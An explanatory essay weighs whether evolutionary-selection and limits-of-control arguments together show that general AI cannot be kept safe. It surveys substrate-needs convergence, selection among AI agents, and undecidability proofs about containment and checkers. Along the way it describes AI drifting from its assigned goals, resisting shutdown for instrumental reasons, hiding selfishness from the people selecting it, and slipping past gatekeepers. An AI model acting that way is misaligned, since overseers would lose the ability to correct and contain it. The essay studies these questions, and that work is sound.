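# Whether the evolution argument and the limits-of-control argument are both needed to show that general AI cannot be kept safe

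## What are the two arguments, and what does “jointly required” mean?

General AI is AI that can learn and act across an open-ended range of tasks and environments, unlike a program that only plays chess. AI safety researchers mostly assume that people could keep such a system safe if they found the right methods. A small group of writers argues that no such methods exist, and that the only safe course is not to build general AI. They base this on two arguments, one about evolution and one about the limits of control, and usually present them as a single case, though it is far from obvious that the case needs both.

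The evolution argument starts with the parts of a general AI, which are its code, its chips and machines, and the connections between them. These parts wear out, learn and change. Versions of a part that can persist or multiply at different rates are called variants. Selection is the process by which variants become more common when their effects help them persist or multiply, and it can happen without anyone intending it. According to the argument, selection will eventually favour parts that serve the system's own upkeep and growth over parts that serve the goals its designers gave it.

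The limits-of-control argument is that no method can guarantee that a general AI's effects stay within set bounds. Controlling a system to prevent harm means sensing its effects, modelling them, comparing them with a target and correcting those that stray. But sensors catch only part of what happens, models simplify, corrections arrive late, and no general procedure can answer certain questions about programs.

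The theory of substrate-needs convergence joins the two arguments. A substrate is the physical material a system is made of and must keep replacing, such as silicon hardware or living cells. According to the theory, an AI that can sustain itself will drift towards whatever its hardware needs, nothing will be able to stop it, and Earth will eventually become uninhabitable for humans.

### Where the arguments come from

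The theory goes back to Forrest Landry, a philosopher and researcher who set out a version of it in a dialogue called "No People as Pets". Roman Yen retells the dialogue for lay readers in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. Silicon machinery and carbon-based life need different temperatures, pressures and chemicals, so they could coexist only with a barrier between them. Humans lack the means to maintain such a barrier, so the AI would have to do it, perfectly and forever. It would do so only in exchange for something, and humans would have nothing to offer, because machines would outdo them at physical work and thinking and would have no use for human reproduction.

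Linda Linsefors, commenting under Yen's summary, objected that this only restates the familiar alignment problem of giving an AI goals compatible with human ones. An AI won't care about people if nobody designs it to, but that leaves open whether somebody could. Landry replied partly that creatures with different metabolisms cannot stay aligned, and partly that no form of control could fully constrain an AI's effects. So in this exchange, Landry used the limits of control to answer an objection.

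Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor and credits him with all the technical reasoning, brought the theory to a wider audience of AI safety researchers. *The Control Problem* (Ellen, 2023) defines the main terms and sketches the argument, but leaves out the formal reasoning for brevity. Will Petillo then wrote the nine-step summary that most readers now start from, and Ellen helped edit it for accuracy. *Limits to Control*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists essays on the subject by both of them up to August 2025.

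Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came to the subject separately. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects arguments and evidence from several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. His case is about control and does not depend on hardware and code being selected for their own upkeep. The two lines of work came together in Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, which the organisers announced for 11–13 June 2025 at Yampolskiy's university. The participants included Yampolskiy, Landry and the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose talk was about whether any theoretical limits actually tell us anything.

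### The nine steps

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo (2024) presents substrate-needs convergence as a chain of eight premises and a conclusion. He uses “ASI” (artificial superintelligence) to mean an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself.

| Step | Claim, in paraphrase | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system, however intelligent, can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment completely. | Limits of control |
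| 2 | Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even the AI cannot foresee. | Limits of control |
| 3 | Because of such effects, some newly learned or assembled subsystems will eventually act in more growth-oriented ways than the AI intended. | Evolution |
| 4 | Selection favours those subsystems over the ones that pursue the original goals. | Evolution |
| 5 | Preserving the original goals against selection takes more control than any system can have. | Joins the two |
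| 6 | Goals that serve the subsystems' own needs most efficiently gradually replace all others. | Evolution |
| 7 | Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs. | Physical needs |
| 8 | Self-sustaining machines will outcompete biological life. | Competition |
| 9 | The AI therefore expands and, over the long term, destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with. | Conclusion |

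Step 5 belongs to both arguments because it compares how much control the AI would need, which selection determines, with how much it could have, which the limits of control determine. The arguments also connect earlier, though less visibly, because the unforeseeable effects in step 2 supply the variation that selection acts on in steps 3 and 4.

Petillo does not say whether he believes the chain of argument. He tries to show only that it is plausible, not that it is likely or proven, though he notes that some researchers regard the theory as provably true. In the discussion under his essay, several people identified step 5 as the crux. One reader objected that small errors need not build up, since engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. A defender of the argument replied that this amounts to rejecting step 5, and agreed that if step 5 is false, the rest of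 the argument fails, including its conclusion.

### Two words with several meanings

Ellen uses “general AI” in a much narrower sense than usual. In *The Control Problem* it means self-sufficient learning machinery, which needs no humans to operate or to maintain and produce its components. An economy that automated its whole chain of production would count. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, did not count, and Ellen placed it in a gap between narrow and general AI. *Limits to Control*, the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the same field, uses the clearer term “fully autonomous AI” for an assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning and maintaining itself without humans or other organic life.

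Yampolskiy considers yet another kind of system, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He chooses this worst case because anyone who can control the hardest system can also control easier ones. But a proof that the hardest system can't be controlled wouldn't show that easier ones can't be, and Yampolskiy leaves those cases to future work.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines system A as controlling system B if A can influence B so as to reach the states that A wants. Ellen quotes this definition, so the two share it at least in wording, and adds the steps control takes in practice, a loop of detecting, modelling, simulating, comparing and correcting.

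The writers differ over who does the controlling, though. In Yampolskiy's paper it is usually people. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the AI is in charge, and the car stops at the gym without being told to because it has decided that a workout would do the passenger good. Yampolskiy thinks that neither human control nor AI control provides safety, but he also says that losing control to an AI would not necessarily be catastrophic.

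In substrate-needs convergence, the AI itself is the controller that fails. Even an AI that aims to protect people may be unable to control its own components. Showing that humans cannot control a superintelligence is therefore not enough to establish step 5, which also requires that the superintelligence cannot control itself.

### Four conclusions that are easy to confuse

The claim that general AI is *not proven safe* describes the state of knowledge. Yampolskiy found no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable, even in principle. He found that people who had called it unsolvable also lacked rigorous arguments, so he set out to supply them.

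The claim that general AI's safety *cannot be guaranteed* is stronger. A guarantee is an assurance that a property holds in every case it covers, so a low failure rate is not a guarantee. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. Ellen goes much further with what he calls "uncontainability", the claim that nobody could soundly guarantee even that the *probability* of human extinction stays below some reasonable ceiling. The two claims differ because engineers can say a lot about how often aircraft crash, even though no airline can promise that none of its aircraft ever will.

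To call failure *likely* is to make a forecast, and it doesn't follow from the absence of a guarantee. Yampolskiy quotes a writer named Baumann who had no guarantee to offer and still put the chance of successful alignment at about 80%, after allowing for more pessimistic views. (Baumann meant alignment with the goals of an AI's operators, which is less than the survival of humanity over centuries.)

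Finally, step 9 amounts to the claim that failure is *certain*. Ellen calls this “convergence”, meaning that the chance of lethal outcomes necessarily tends towards certainty over the long term. Much depends on what “long term” means. Ellen says it means infinite time in theory and decades to centuries in practice. He also reports Landry's estimate that extinction would take less than 500 years, giving qualitative reasons for it but no calculation. A commenter on Petillo's essay suspected that the proofs rely on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens, but Petillo denied this.

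To illustrate the commenter's worry, suppose the risk of catastrophe is a constant r per year. The chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is then 1 − (1 − r)^T, which approaches 1 as T grows, however small r is. But if r is one in ten thousand, the chance over 500 years is only about 5%. So “failure tends to certainty” can be true of a system that will very probably stay safe for centuries. To support a practical warning, the theory has to show that the yearly risk is high or that it rises. For one system over one fixed period, certain failure implies likely failure, likely failure rules out a sound guarantee, and where no guarantee is possible nobody has a valid proof of safety, but none of these inferences works in reverse.

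“Intractable” describes a problem rather than the prospects of a system, and means that no feasible method can solve it. This is a weaker claim than logical impossibility but a stronger one than being unsolved so far. Brcic and Yampolskiy use the word more narrowly, for cases where physical limits on memory or computing power prevent anyone from reaching a solution efficiently. “Impossible” can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that “I can't see any way to do that”, and people switch between the two senses. Yampolskiy takes this distinction from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and aims at a proof. In a later survey, he and Brcic mark his uncontrollability result as less than rigorous and as holding under “degenerate conditions”, so it is doubtful how close he came to one.

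Whether the lack of a guarantee makes safety intractable depends on what counts as solving the problem. If a solution must come with a guarantee, then proving that no guarantee is possible shows that safety is intractable. Yampolskiy requires a guarantee because, where the existence of humanity is at stake, he writes, “there is no such thing as partial safety”. Someone who would be satisfied with good evidence that the risk is small can accept all his premises and still regard the problem as open.

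### Linked and convergent premises

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it ensures the result by itself. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, since wet wood may not light even when there is plenty of oxygen. The evolution argument and the limits-of-control argument are *jointly required* if removing either one leaves the conclusion that general AI cannot be kept safe unsupported. The conclusion may still be true without that support, and two arguments can both be necessary without being sufficient together.

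In informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, premises can be linked or convergent. They are linked when neither is a reason for the conclusion without the other, as in “The last train leaves at eleven, and it is already ten past, so we have missed it.” They are convergent when each is a reason by itself, as in “Let's not eat there. It's expensive, and the food is bad.” Even if the restaurant isn't expensive, the bad food is still a reason not to eat there. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, likewise describes linked arguments as sufficient for a conclusion only when taken together.

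The usual way to tell linked arguments from convergent ones is to change or withdraw a premise and see how that affects the argument. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) describes two versions of this test. One checks whether each premise is relevant to the conclusion by itself, and the other checks whether each premise supports the conclusion independently. The tests don't always give an answer, and *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2017) allows that for some arguments there may be no fact about which kind they are.

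Petillo's chain is one of the clearer cases where both arguments are needed. Without selection (steps 3, 4 and 6), the machine would still have side effects that nobody can foresee, but nothing would make them accumulate in one direction. Selection would still favour growth without the limits of control (steps 1, 2 and 5), but a watchful superintelligence might counteract it. Step 9 loses its support if either argument is removed, so the two are linked in this proof. Steps 7 and 8 are linked too, because a growing population of machines could leave living things alone if it had no conflict with them.

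This shows only whether *this* proof needs both arguments. Whether *any* proof of the same conclusion would need both is a much harder question. Mathematicians have proved Pythagoras's theorem in many ways, and a lemma that one proof needs may not appear in another. Other routes already lead to conclusions near Petillo's. Yampolskiy argues, without using substrate needs, that nobody can guarantee safety. Petillo himself says that he assumed an aligned AI only because an unaligned one would probably kill everyone “for reasons that don't require SNC”, his abbreviation for substrate-needs convergence. Neither route leads to certain extinction for every general AI regardless of its values, so neither shows that step 9 can be proved without both arguments. But the claim that every possible proof requires both also covers proofs that nobody has written yet, and a single proof that didn't use selection,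 or didn't use the limits of control, would refute it.

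## Why would a general AI evolve away from the goals it was given?

Chips, cables and motors wear out, and replacing them currently takes people. Ellen's fully autonomous AI would have to replace them without people, and to run the mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations as well as the data centres. The system's parts would build their own replacements, and Ellen thinks this is enough for evolution to begin.

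### From worn-out parts to selection

Ellen uses "code" to mean any stable arrangement inside the machinery that affects what the machinery does. This includes software, the layout of a circuit, and the way two machines connect. Biologists can focus on DNA because it keeps its structure while most of the cell around it keeps changing. In a machine, almost everything solid keeps its structure, which means far more of its structure can carry over from one generation of parts to the next.

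New versions of this code keep appearing. Some come from learning, since an AI that has to cope with a changing world must keep computing new code from what it senses and the code it already has. Others come from manufacturing, because no two manufactured parts are exactly alike. Each version affects its surroundings, and some of these effects help or hinder the repair, rebuilding or copying of the hardware that holds it, so selection can favor some versions over others.

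Suppose an AI runs a hundred chip factories, and each learns its own way of ordering spare parts. One factory happens to hoard them. It has fewer stoppages than the rest, so the AI copies its settings to the others. Every factory now hoards spare parts, though neither the AI nor its designers intended this. Ellen calls this implicit learning, as opposed to the explicit learning that the AI computes. He expects many small changes like this to add up, and their combined effect to be more machinery.

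One of his readers correctly objected that a feedback loop is not enough for evolution. A thermostat and the temperature of a room affect each other, but the thermostat doesn't evolve.

### The three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin worked out what else it takes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, puts Lewontin's conditions in a form that fits machines as well as organisms:

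1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions of an individual tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

None of this depends on DNA. Retention requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, not that they be copies. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Developers carried much of each version over into the next, users switched from Internet Explorer to Chrome, and Microsoft later built its new browser on the same technology as Chrome.

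He also appeals to the Price equation, which splits the change in the average of a trait into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in one individual, w is the number of successors it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its successors. The first term measures selection, and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes to the trait between one version and the next, including those from learning and repair.

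Let z stand for how far a part's code serves growth at the expense of the assigned goal. Ellen argues that selection must occur, because otherwise none of quadrillions of variants could ever have an advantage. If each variant independently had a probability p of having no advantage, the probability that all n of them had none would be pⁿ, which is practically zero when n is that large. This is a good argument that selection acts on some traits, but it doesn't show that the first term is large, or that growth is the trait that benefits. It also doesn't establish the value of the second term. If the AI notices parts that stray from the assigned goal and retrains them, the second term is negative, and the average of z may not change. The limits-of-control argument addresses how many of these parts the AI could notice.

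### One AI as a population of parts

Ellen's most unusual claim is that a single AI without rivals also meets the three conditions. Several readers doubted this, because selection seems to need a population in which some members lose out to others, and a lone superintelligence has no competitors.

Ellen replies that the population consists of the AI's parts. Different pieces of hardware store different code, which gives variation. Much of that code stays where it is or passes to new hardware, which gives retention. Some parts last longer than others or are rebuilt more often, which gives differential fitness. He calls all this code a "code pool", by analogy with a species' gene pool. He thinks it hardly matters whether the AI began as one system or several, because machines exchange information so fast that nobody could say where one agent ends and the next begins.

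The human body makes this somewhat plausible, but it also shows that little may follow from it. A body is a population of cells that vary, pass on their mutations when they divide, and multiply at different rates. Sometimes a line of cells evolves in a way that harms the body, causing cancer, but most bodies keep working for decades. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich class cell growth inside an organism as a marginal case of natural selection, because a cell's survival there does not depend on its fitness. Ellen himself points out that machine parts depend on one another more rigidly than members of a natural population. When one transistor in a series circuit fails, the whole circuit stops. A part that grew by harming its neighbours would soon damage the hardware it runs on.

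Ellen answers that successful variants need not be parasites, although he introduces the idea with one. Toxoplasma, a single-celled organism, gets into a rat's brain and removes its fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host. A tiny piece of code can therefore redirect a far more capable animal. In an AI, however, variants could also spread by helping the rest of the machinery to grow. The safeguard that people had built in would then be holding back growth. Ellen compares this safeguard to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove the safeguard.

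The evolution argument doesn't quite work for an AI that is alone in the world, because selection among its parts acts only on differences between them. If a safeguard slows every factory by the same 2%, no factory gains on any other, and there is no rival AI to overtake the whole system. The safeguard is in danger only when some parts apply it less strictly than others. Ellen would expect such differences, because the parts keep learning in different places. Some of his readers suggested storing the complete code in every part, as nearly every cell stores the whole genome, or putting an unchanging core in charge of everything else. Whether such a design could suppress every deviation is again a question about control.

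Another objection is that computers routinely copy software without error, so it is unclear where variation would come from. Boudry and Friederich observe that most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation, which makes them marginal cases too. Ellen agrees that comparing a flipped bit with a stored copy will correct it, but random errors were never his main source of variation. An AI that has to keep learning changes its own code, and no stored copy contains what it has yet to learn. Hardware also differs from piece to piece, even when the software is identical. The objection is stronger for goals, since an AI might be able to store those unchanged while it learns everything else.

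### How fast would it go?

Evolution has a reputation among AI safety researchers for being slow, which Ellen traces to a model he attributes to Yudkowsky. In this model, new genes arise through random copying errors, pass only from parents to offspring, and spread if they carry a constant advantage, such as 3%. A variant with a constant advantage s needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N, by a standard approximation. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, this takes about 770 generations, or some 19,000 years at 25 years per generation.

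Ellen thinks that almost none of this carries over to machines. Code can spread from one existing machine to another without a factory having to build a new one. Changes to the code need not be random, because the AI computes many of them. They can also reuse code that has already worked elsewhere, whereas a random change to working code is more likely to break it. Organisms also reuse what has worked elsewhere. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes that evolved in quite different bacteria. It suggests that a language model could similarly work out which functions it needed to survive and then find code that provided them.

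Ellen also rejects the assumption that an advantage stays constant, since an advantage measured in one environment may disappear or become a disadvantage in another. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant gives a person some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, and the protection is useless where there is no malaria.

Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same features. They argue that when developers share improvements freely, lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens. They add that a process becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. This affects Ellen's conclusion as well as his terminology. A gene that passes only from parent to offspring does well only if the animal carrying it does well, but code that is copied between machines can spread whether or not it helps them survive. Such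 horizontal copying therefore speeds up change but weakens the reason to expect that change to serve the hardware's needs. And if the AI designs most of the new variants, its present goals influence which ones appear.

Ellen estimates that human extinction would take “at most hundreds of years”. He points out that factories can make hardware in days or months, while people take decades to grow up, and that machines could start from functions that already exist. He also relies on the trend in technology's energy use, which has grown roughly exponentially for about a thousand years. If this continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead within 400 years. But this extrapolation gives the same result without AI, so it doesn't show how fast the parts of an AI would evolve.

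Ellen admits that he hasn't calculated any rates. Landry and Sandberg had planned to work through some of the reasoning at the workshop in 2025, but other discussions prevented this. The formula above is far too simple to replace that work, but it gives some idea of how much depends on the missing numbers. With a new generation of parts every month, a variant with a 3% advantage would take about 64 years to spread, while one with a 0.01% advantage would take about 19,000 years.

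One reader suspected that selection would be so weak, and a superintelligence so good at correcting errors, that nobody could measure the effect before the Sun died. Ellen replied that organic life took about 3.4 billion years to produce a species able to kill all humans, which is a little less than the Sun has left, and that artificial evolution would be much faster. He calls the first figure an initial upper bound, but the time one process took is not an upper bound on a different process, so his reply depends on the claim about speed. Both expected that if technology stood still, cultures devoted to reproduction would come to dominate human societies, which the reader estimated would happen within a few thousand generations. They disagreed about whether a mind that could foresee this kind of change could prevent it in itself.

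### Why the drift would hurt people

The step from drift to extinction relies on what hardware needs. Human bodies depend on continuous chemical reactions, which stop or go wrong outside a narrow range of temperatures. Hardware works because its molecules stay in place, as they do in rock, and shaping it takes extreme conditions. Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and the rooms in which chips are etched are toxic. Ellen argues that selection for anything that produces more hardware will therefore favour conditions that people can't survive. The conflict is one-sided, because machines can function in the conditions in which people live.

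Furnace temperatures prove little by themselves. Finished hardware is stable at the temperatures and pressures found on most of the Earth's surface, as Ellen says, and factories already keep their heat inside walls. He considers temperature a misleading example because engineers can measure and control it. He says hardware would also come to depend on countless subtler conditions that no control system tracked, but he doesn't specify them, so the claim is hard to assess.

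His other reason is that people and machines would compete for resources. Where both need the same atoms or energy, whatever one uses is lost to the other, and machines that outdid people at every kind of work could take what they needed. This part of the argument depends on the machinery continuing to grow until there isn't enough for both, not on exotic chemistry.

A critic proposed several ways out for an AI that still cared about people. It could move most of its machinery to uninhabited planets, rebuild itself out of biological material, or shut itself down if nothing else worked. Only one of these has to succeed. Ellen answers that a biological AI would no longer be artificial and would lose the standardised parts that make machines so fast. He says the other proposals assume an aligned AI, when the question is whether an AI could stay aligned. That objection is fair over the long run,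 but if drift takes centuries, an AI that starts out aligned has plenty of time to leave, so the timescale matters even if drift is inevitable.

### Selection compared with planning

People who worry about AI more often appeal to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line, “You can't fetch coffee if you're dead.” A coffee-fetching robot would protect itself because it had worked out that it needed to. Selection doesn't require such planning, and the factories in the earlier example hoard spare parts although nobody has worked out that they should. But selection takes many rounds of copying or replacement, while instrumental convergence could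 affect a single agent on its first day of operation.

The two ideas also have different implications for the original goal. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to keep that goal, because it would fetch less coffee without it. An agent with enough foresight would therefore try to prevent the drift that Ellen predicts. Ellen replies that learning is more basic than goals, and that any code that implements a goal has to keep itself going among all the other code. If it fails, the goal disappears.

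That is plainly true of a goal that gets the AI destroyed, but many goals do little to hinder its survival. One reader asked whether the argument proves too much, since it seems to imply that no such system can hold a lasting preference for anything except survival. If a goal doesn't hinder the machinery's survival at all, selection doesn't act against it. Ellen's argument therefore requires that protecting people does hinder it, which is one more reason the argument depends so heavily on the claim about incompatible physical needs.

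Boudry finds natural selection a more convincing threat than instrumental convergence. He writes that selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation go together. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he calls the argument from instrumental convergence weak and speculative. Hendrycks also sets instrumental convergence aside in favour of what he calls “fitness convergence”, and the two don't always predict the same behaviour. An agent that hoards power may spread less of its own information than one that gives some to its offspring, and an agent may even do best by sacrificing itself for others like it.

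### Competing agents, or domestic animals?

Hendrycks expects selection to take place among many AI agents, built by and for rival companies and armed forces, so his argument doesn't require the parts of a single AI to evolve. Companies adapt and copy the agents that do well and drop the rest. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and competitors will imitate it. Hendrycks calls the winners selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, without implying that they intend to. An AI so charming that its users would protest at its deletion is already selfish in this sense.

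Hendrycks thinks people can counter natural selection by designing agents with better motives, constraining what they do and setting up institutions that reward cooperation. He thinks unprecedented global coordination could even stop it by preventing the competition that drives it. He therefore treats the risk as a matter of degree. Ellen thinks he is roughly right about competing agents but objects that he leaves out their parts. She argues that even if one company won and all competition between agents ended, selection would still favour whatever effects the hardware needed.

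Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that breeding is competitive too, and often has gentle results. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions. But breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people is likely to be put down before it has any more puppies. What counts is who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AIs to develop, release and copy, AIs are domesticated. Once AIs copy themselves without supervision they have gone feral, and in that case Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fears. They accuse him of using “natural selection” in two senses. He shows that AI meets a minimal definition, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is doing the choosing. (They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AIs.)

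Hendrycks had anticipated some of this, arguing that people in a competitive market select whatever keeps them in business, which may not be what they would choose freely. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite commercial competition. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it may go bankrupt. They concede that AI has many more uses than a nuclear reactor and is much harder to inspect, but they don't see why either difference would favour selfishness.

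The comparison with aviation is a good one where customers notice the harm, as they would a plane crash, and know whom to blame. Hendrycks is more worried about products that only appear useful, because customers would then reward the appearance of usefulness. An AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to the claim that selection *creates* selfishness, but it is less comforting if selfishness can arise in some other way and selection fails to remove it.

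Evolutionary biologists have recently taken up the subject. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and warn that current trends may soon produce it. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the biologists are more alarmed. According to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the biologists want complete, central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. They worry that such systems could evolve quickly, because they could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Ellen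 also stresses these features.

Boudry responded with a commentary in *PNAS*, which had published their paper. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) write in *Reply to Boudry* that he agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They invoke the precautionary principle, by which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That may justify acting early, but it doesn't settle how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026) make a more practical proposal in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls on its replication.

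Selection might also bring people and machines together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a suggestion by Paul Rainey and his colleague Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged to form the first complex cell. The idea is still speculative, but if it is right, natural selection can make very different partners depend on each other, and incompatible physical needs are not enough to show that one must destroy the other. Landry would reply that machines would have no lasting use for people, so the dependence would be one-sided.

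Most of this debate is about AI that people still breed, or could. A fully autonomous AI is feral by definition, because it makes its own replacement parts. Boudry and Friederich still don't side with Ellen about such an AI, because they think it could become its own breeder. It would decide which new features to develop and which to discard, with more foresight than people have ever had. They ask why an AI far more intelligent than any human would submit to a blind and bumbling process it could replace. Ellen answers that it would have no choice, because it could never keep track of enough of what its own parts were doing.

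## Why might no constraint on a general AI be guaranteed to hold?

Ellen's answer assumes limits on what even a superintelligence can know about its own parts and do about them. Defenders of this view draw on physics, control theory, and computability theory, which studies what programs can determine about other programs. All three contain proven limits, but these concern different things, and people often cite one to support a claim that needs another.

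### What one program can tell about another

In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year may still stop later.

The proof that no program can solve the halting problem starts by assuming that a program H does. Someone could then write another program, D, which takes the code of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own code as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D receives its own code, H's output about D is therefore wrong either way, so H can't exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal proof because,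 in a table showing whether each program down the side stops when given each program's code along the top, D differs from every program at the entry on the diagonal.

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about behaviour. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program is less than a hundred lines long, which another program can easily check. It does apply to whether an agent ever acts outside its permitted set of actions, an example given in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025).

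In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to harm. They argue that containment would not be certain to succeed even if someone wrote a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. To show this, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program, T, and if T ever stops, runs a routine that harms people. T has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it will harm people could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

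Alfonseca and colleagues extend the undecidability result from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program, that the state of the world can supply it with any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms people. These assumptions establish less than they seem to. An ordinary laptop can run any program, given enough memory, but a laptop with no connection to anything can't do much harm whatever it computes. Harm becomes undecidable only if the machine's dangerous actions depend on the results of arbitrary computations. A superintelligence might meet that condition, but being able to simulate every program doesn't imply that it does.

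The theorem's definition of containment is also strict. The control strategy has to stop the machine when it would harm people and let it run otherwise. A strategy that never lets the machine run keeps everyone safe but fails the definition, because it also stops harmless programs. So the theorem rules out a strategy that never makes a mistake in either direction, but it doesn't rule out safety.

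Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general procedure can identify them. When the paper came out, even the case of programs with five internal states was unsettled. The record holder stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about forty others seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. The general problem is still undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge studied individual programs and settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

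### Why safety is harder to confirm than danger

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines where a checker fails. He imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program before it runs and must support each verdict with evidence that a machine could check in finite time. If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", the evidence is the number of steps it takes to do so, which anyone can confirm by running the program that far. No kind of finitely checkable evidence covers every program that keeps the rule.

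His best example is a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century. Testing it for a million or even a billion steps would reveal nothing wrong.

Rules that require an action are harder to check than rules that forbid one. Suppose the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer. A gatekeeper cannot in general confirm that a program obeys this rule, because however many customers the program has answered, the next may wait forever. Nor can it in general confirm that the program breaks the rule, because a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer. This matters for AI safety because people want a general AI to do some things as well as refrain from others.

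A common reply is that real computers are finite and real programs have time limits. Pérez-Acle agrees that a time limit makes these questions decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the time is up. But a program can run the gatekeeper's checking procedure on itself and then act contrary to the verdict. Any checker that finishes well before the time limit is wrong about some program of this kind, so a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program in a sandbox. Finite memory doesn't help much either, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, too many to go through even when m is a few hundred.

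These are worst cases. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle came from programs designed to exploit it and was not typical of the rest. But random programs are a poor guide to intelligent ones, because an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper would look for the unusual cases. The gatekeeper's best defence is to refuse doubtful programs. For that, it needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. Such a list can exist even when there is no perfect division into safe and unsafe programs.

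### Building a program together with its proof

Melo and colleagues accept the theorems but draw an optimistic conclusion from them. Nobody can decide whether an *arbitrary* AI is aligned, but developers can start from a few components and operations that they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can build infinitely many provably aligned AIs this way. Many other AIs will be impossible to classify, but nobody has to build those.

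One of their examples is an ordinary neural network, which does a fixed amount of computation on each input and so always stops. If the input is L bits long, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, so alignment is decidable, but the testing would take far too long. A message of forty characters at eight bits each already allows 2³²⁰ possibilities, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also suggest a more practical method, a filter in which a second program, the judge, examines each output before release and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. Every output that leaves the system then passes the judge's check, whatever the network inside does.

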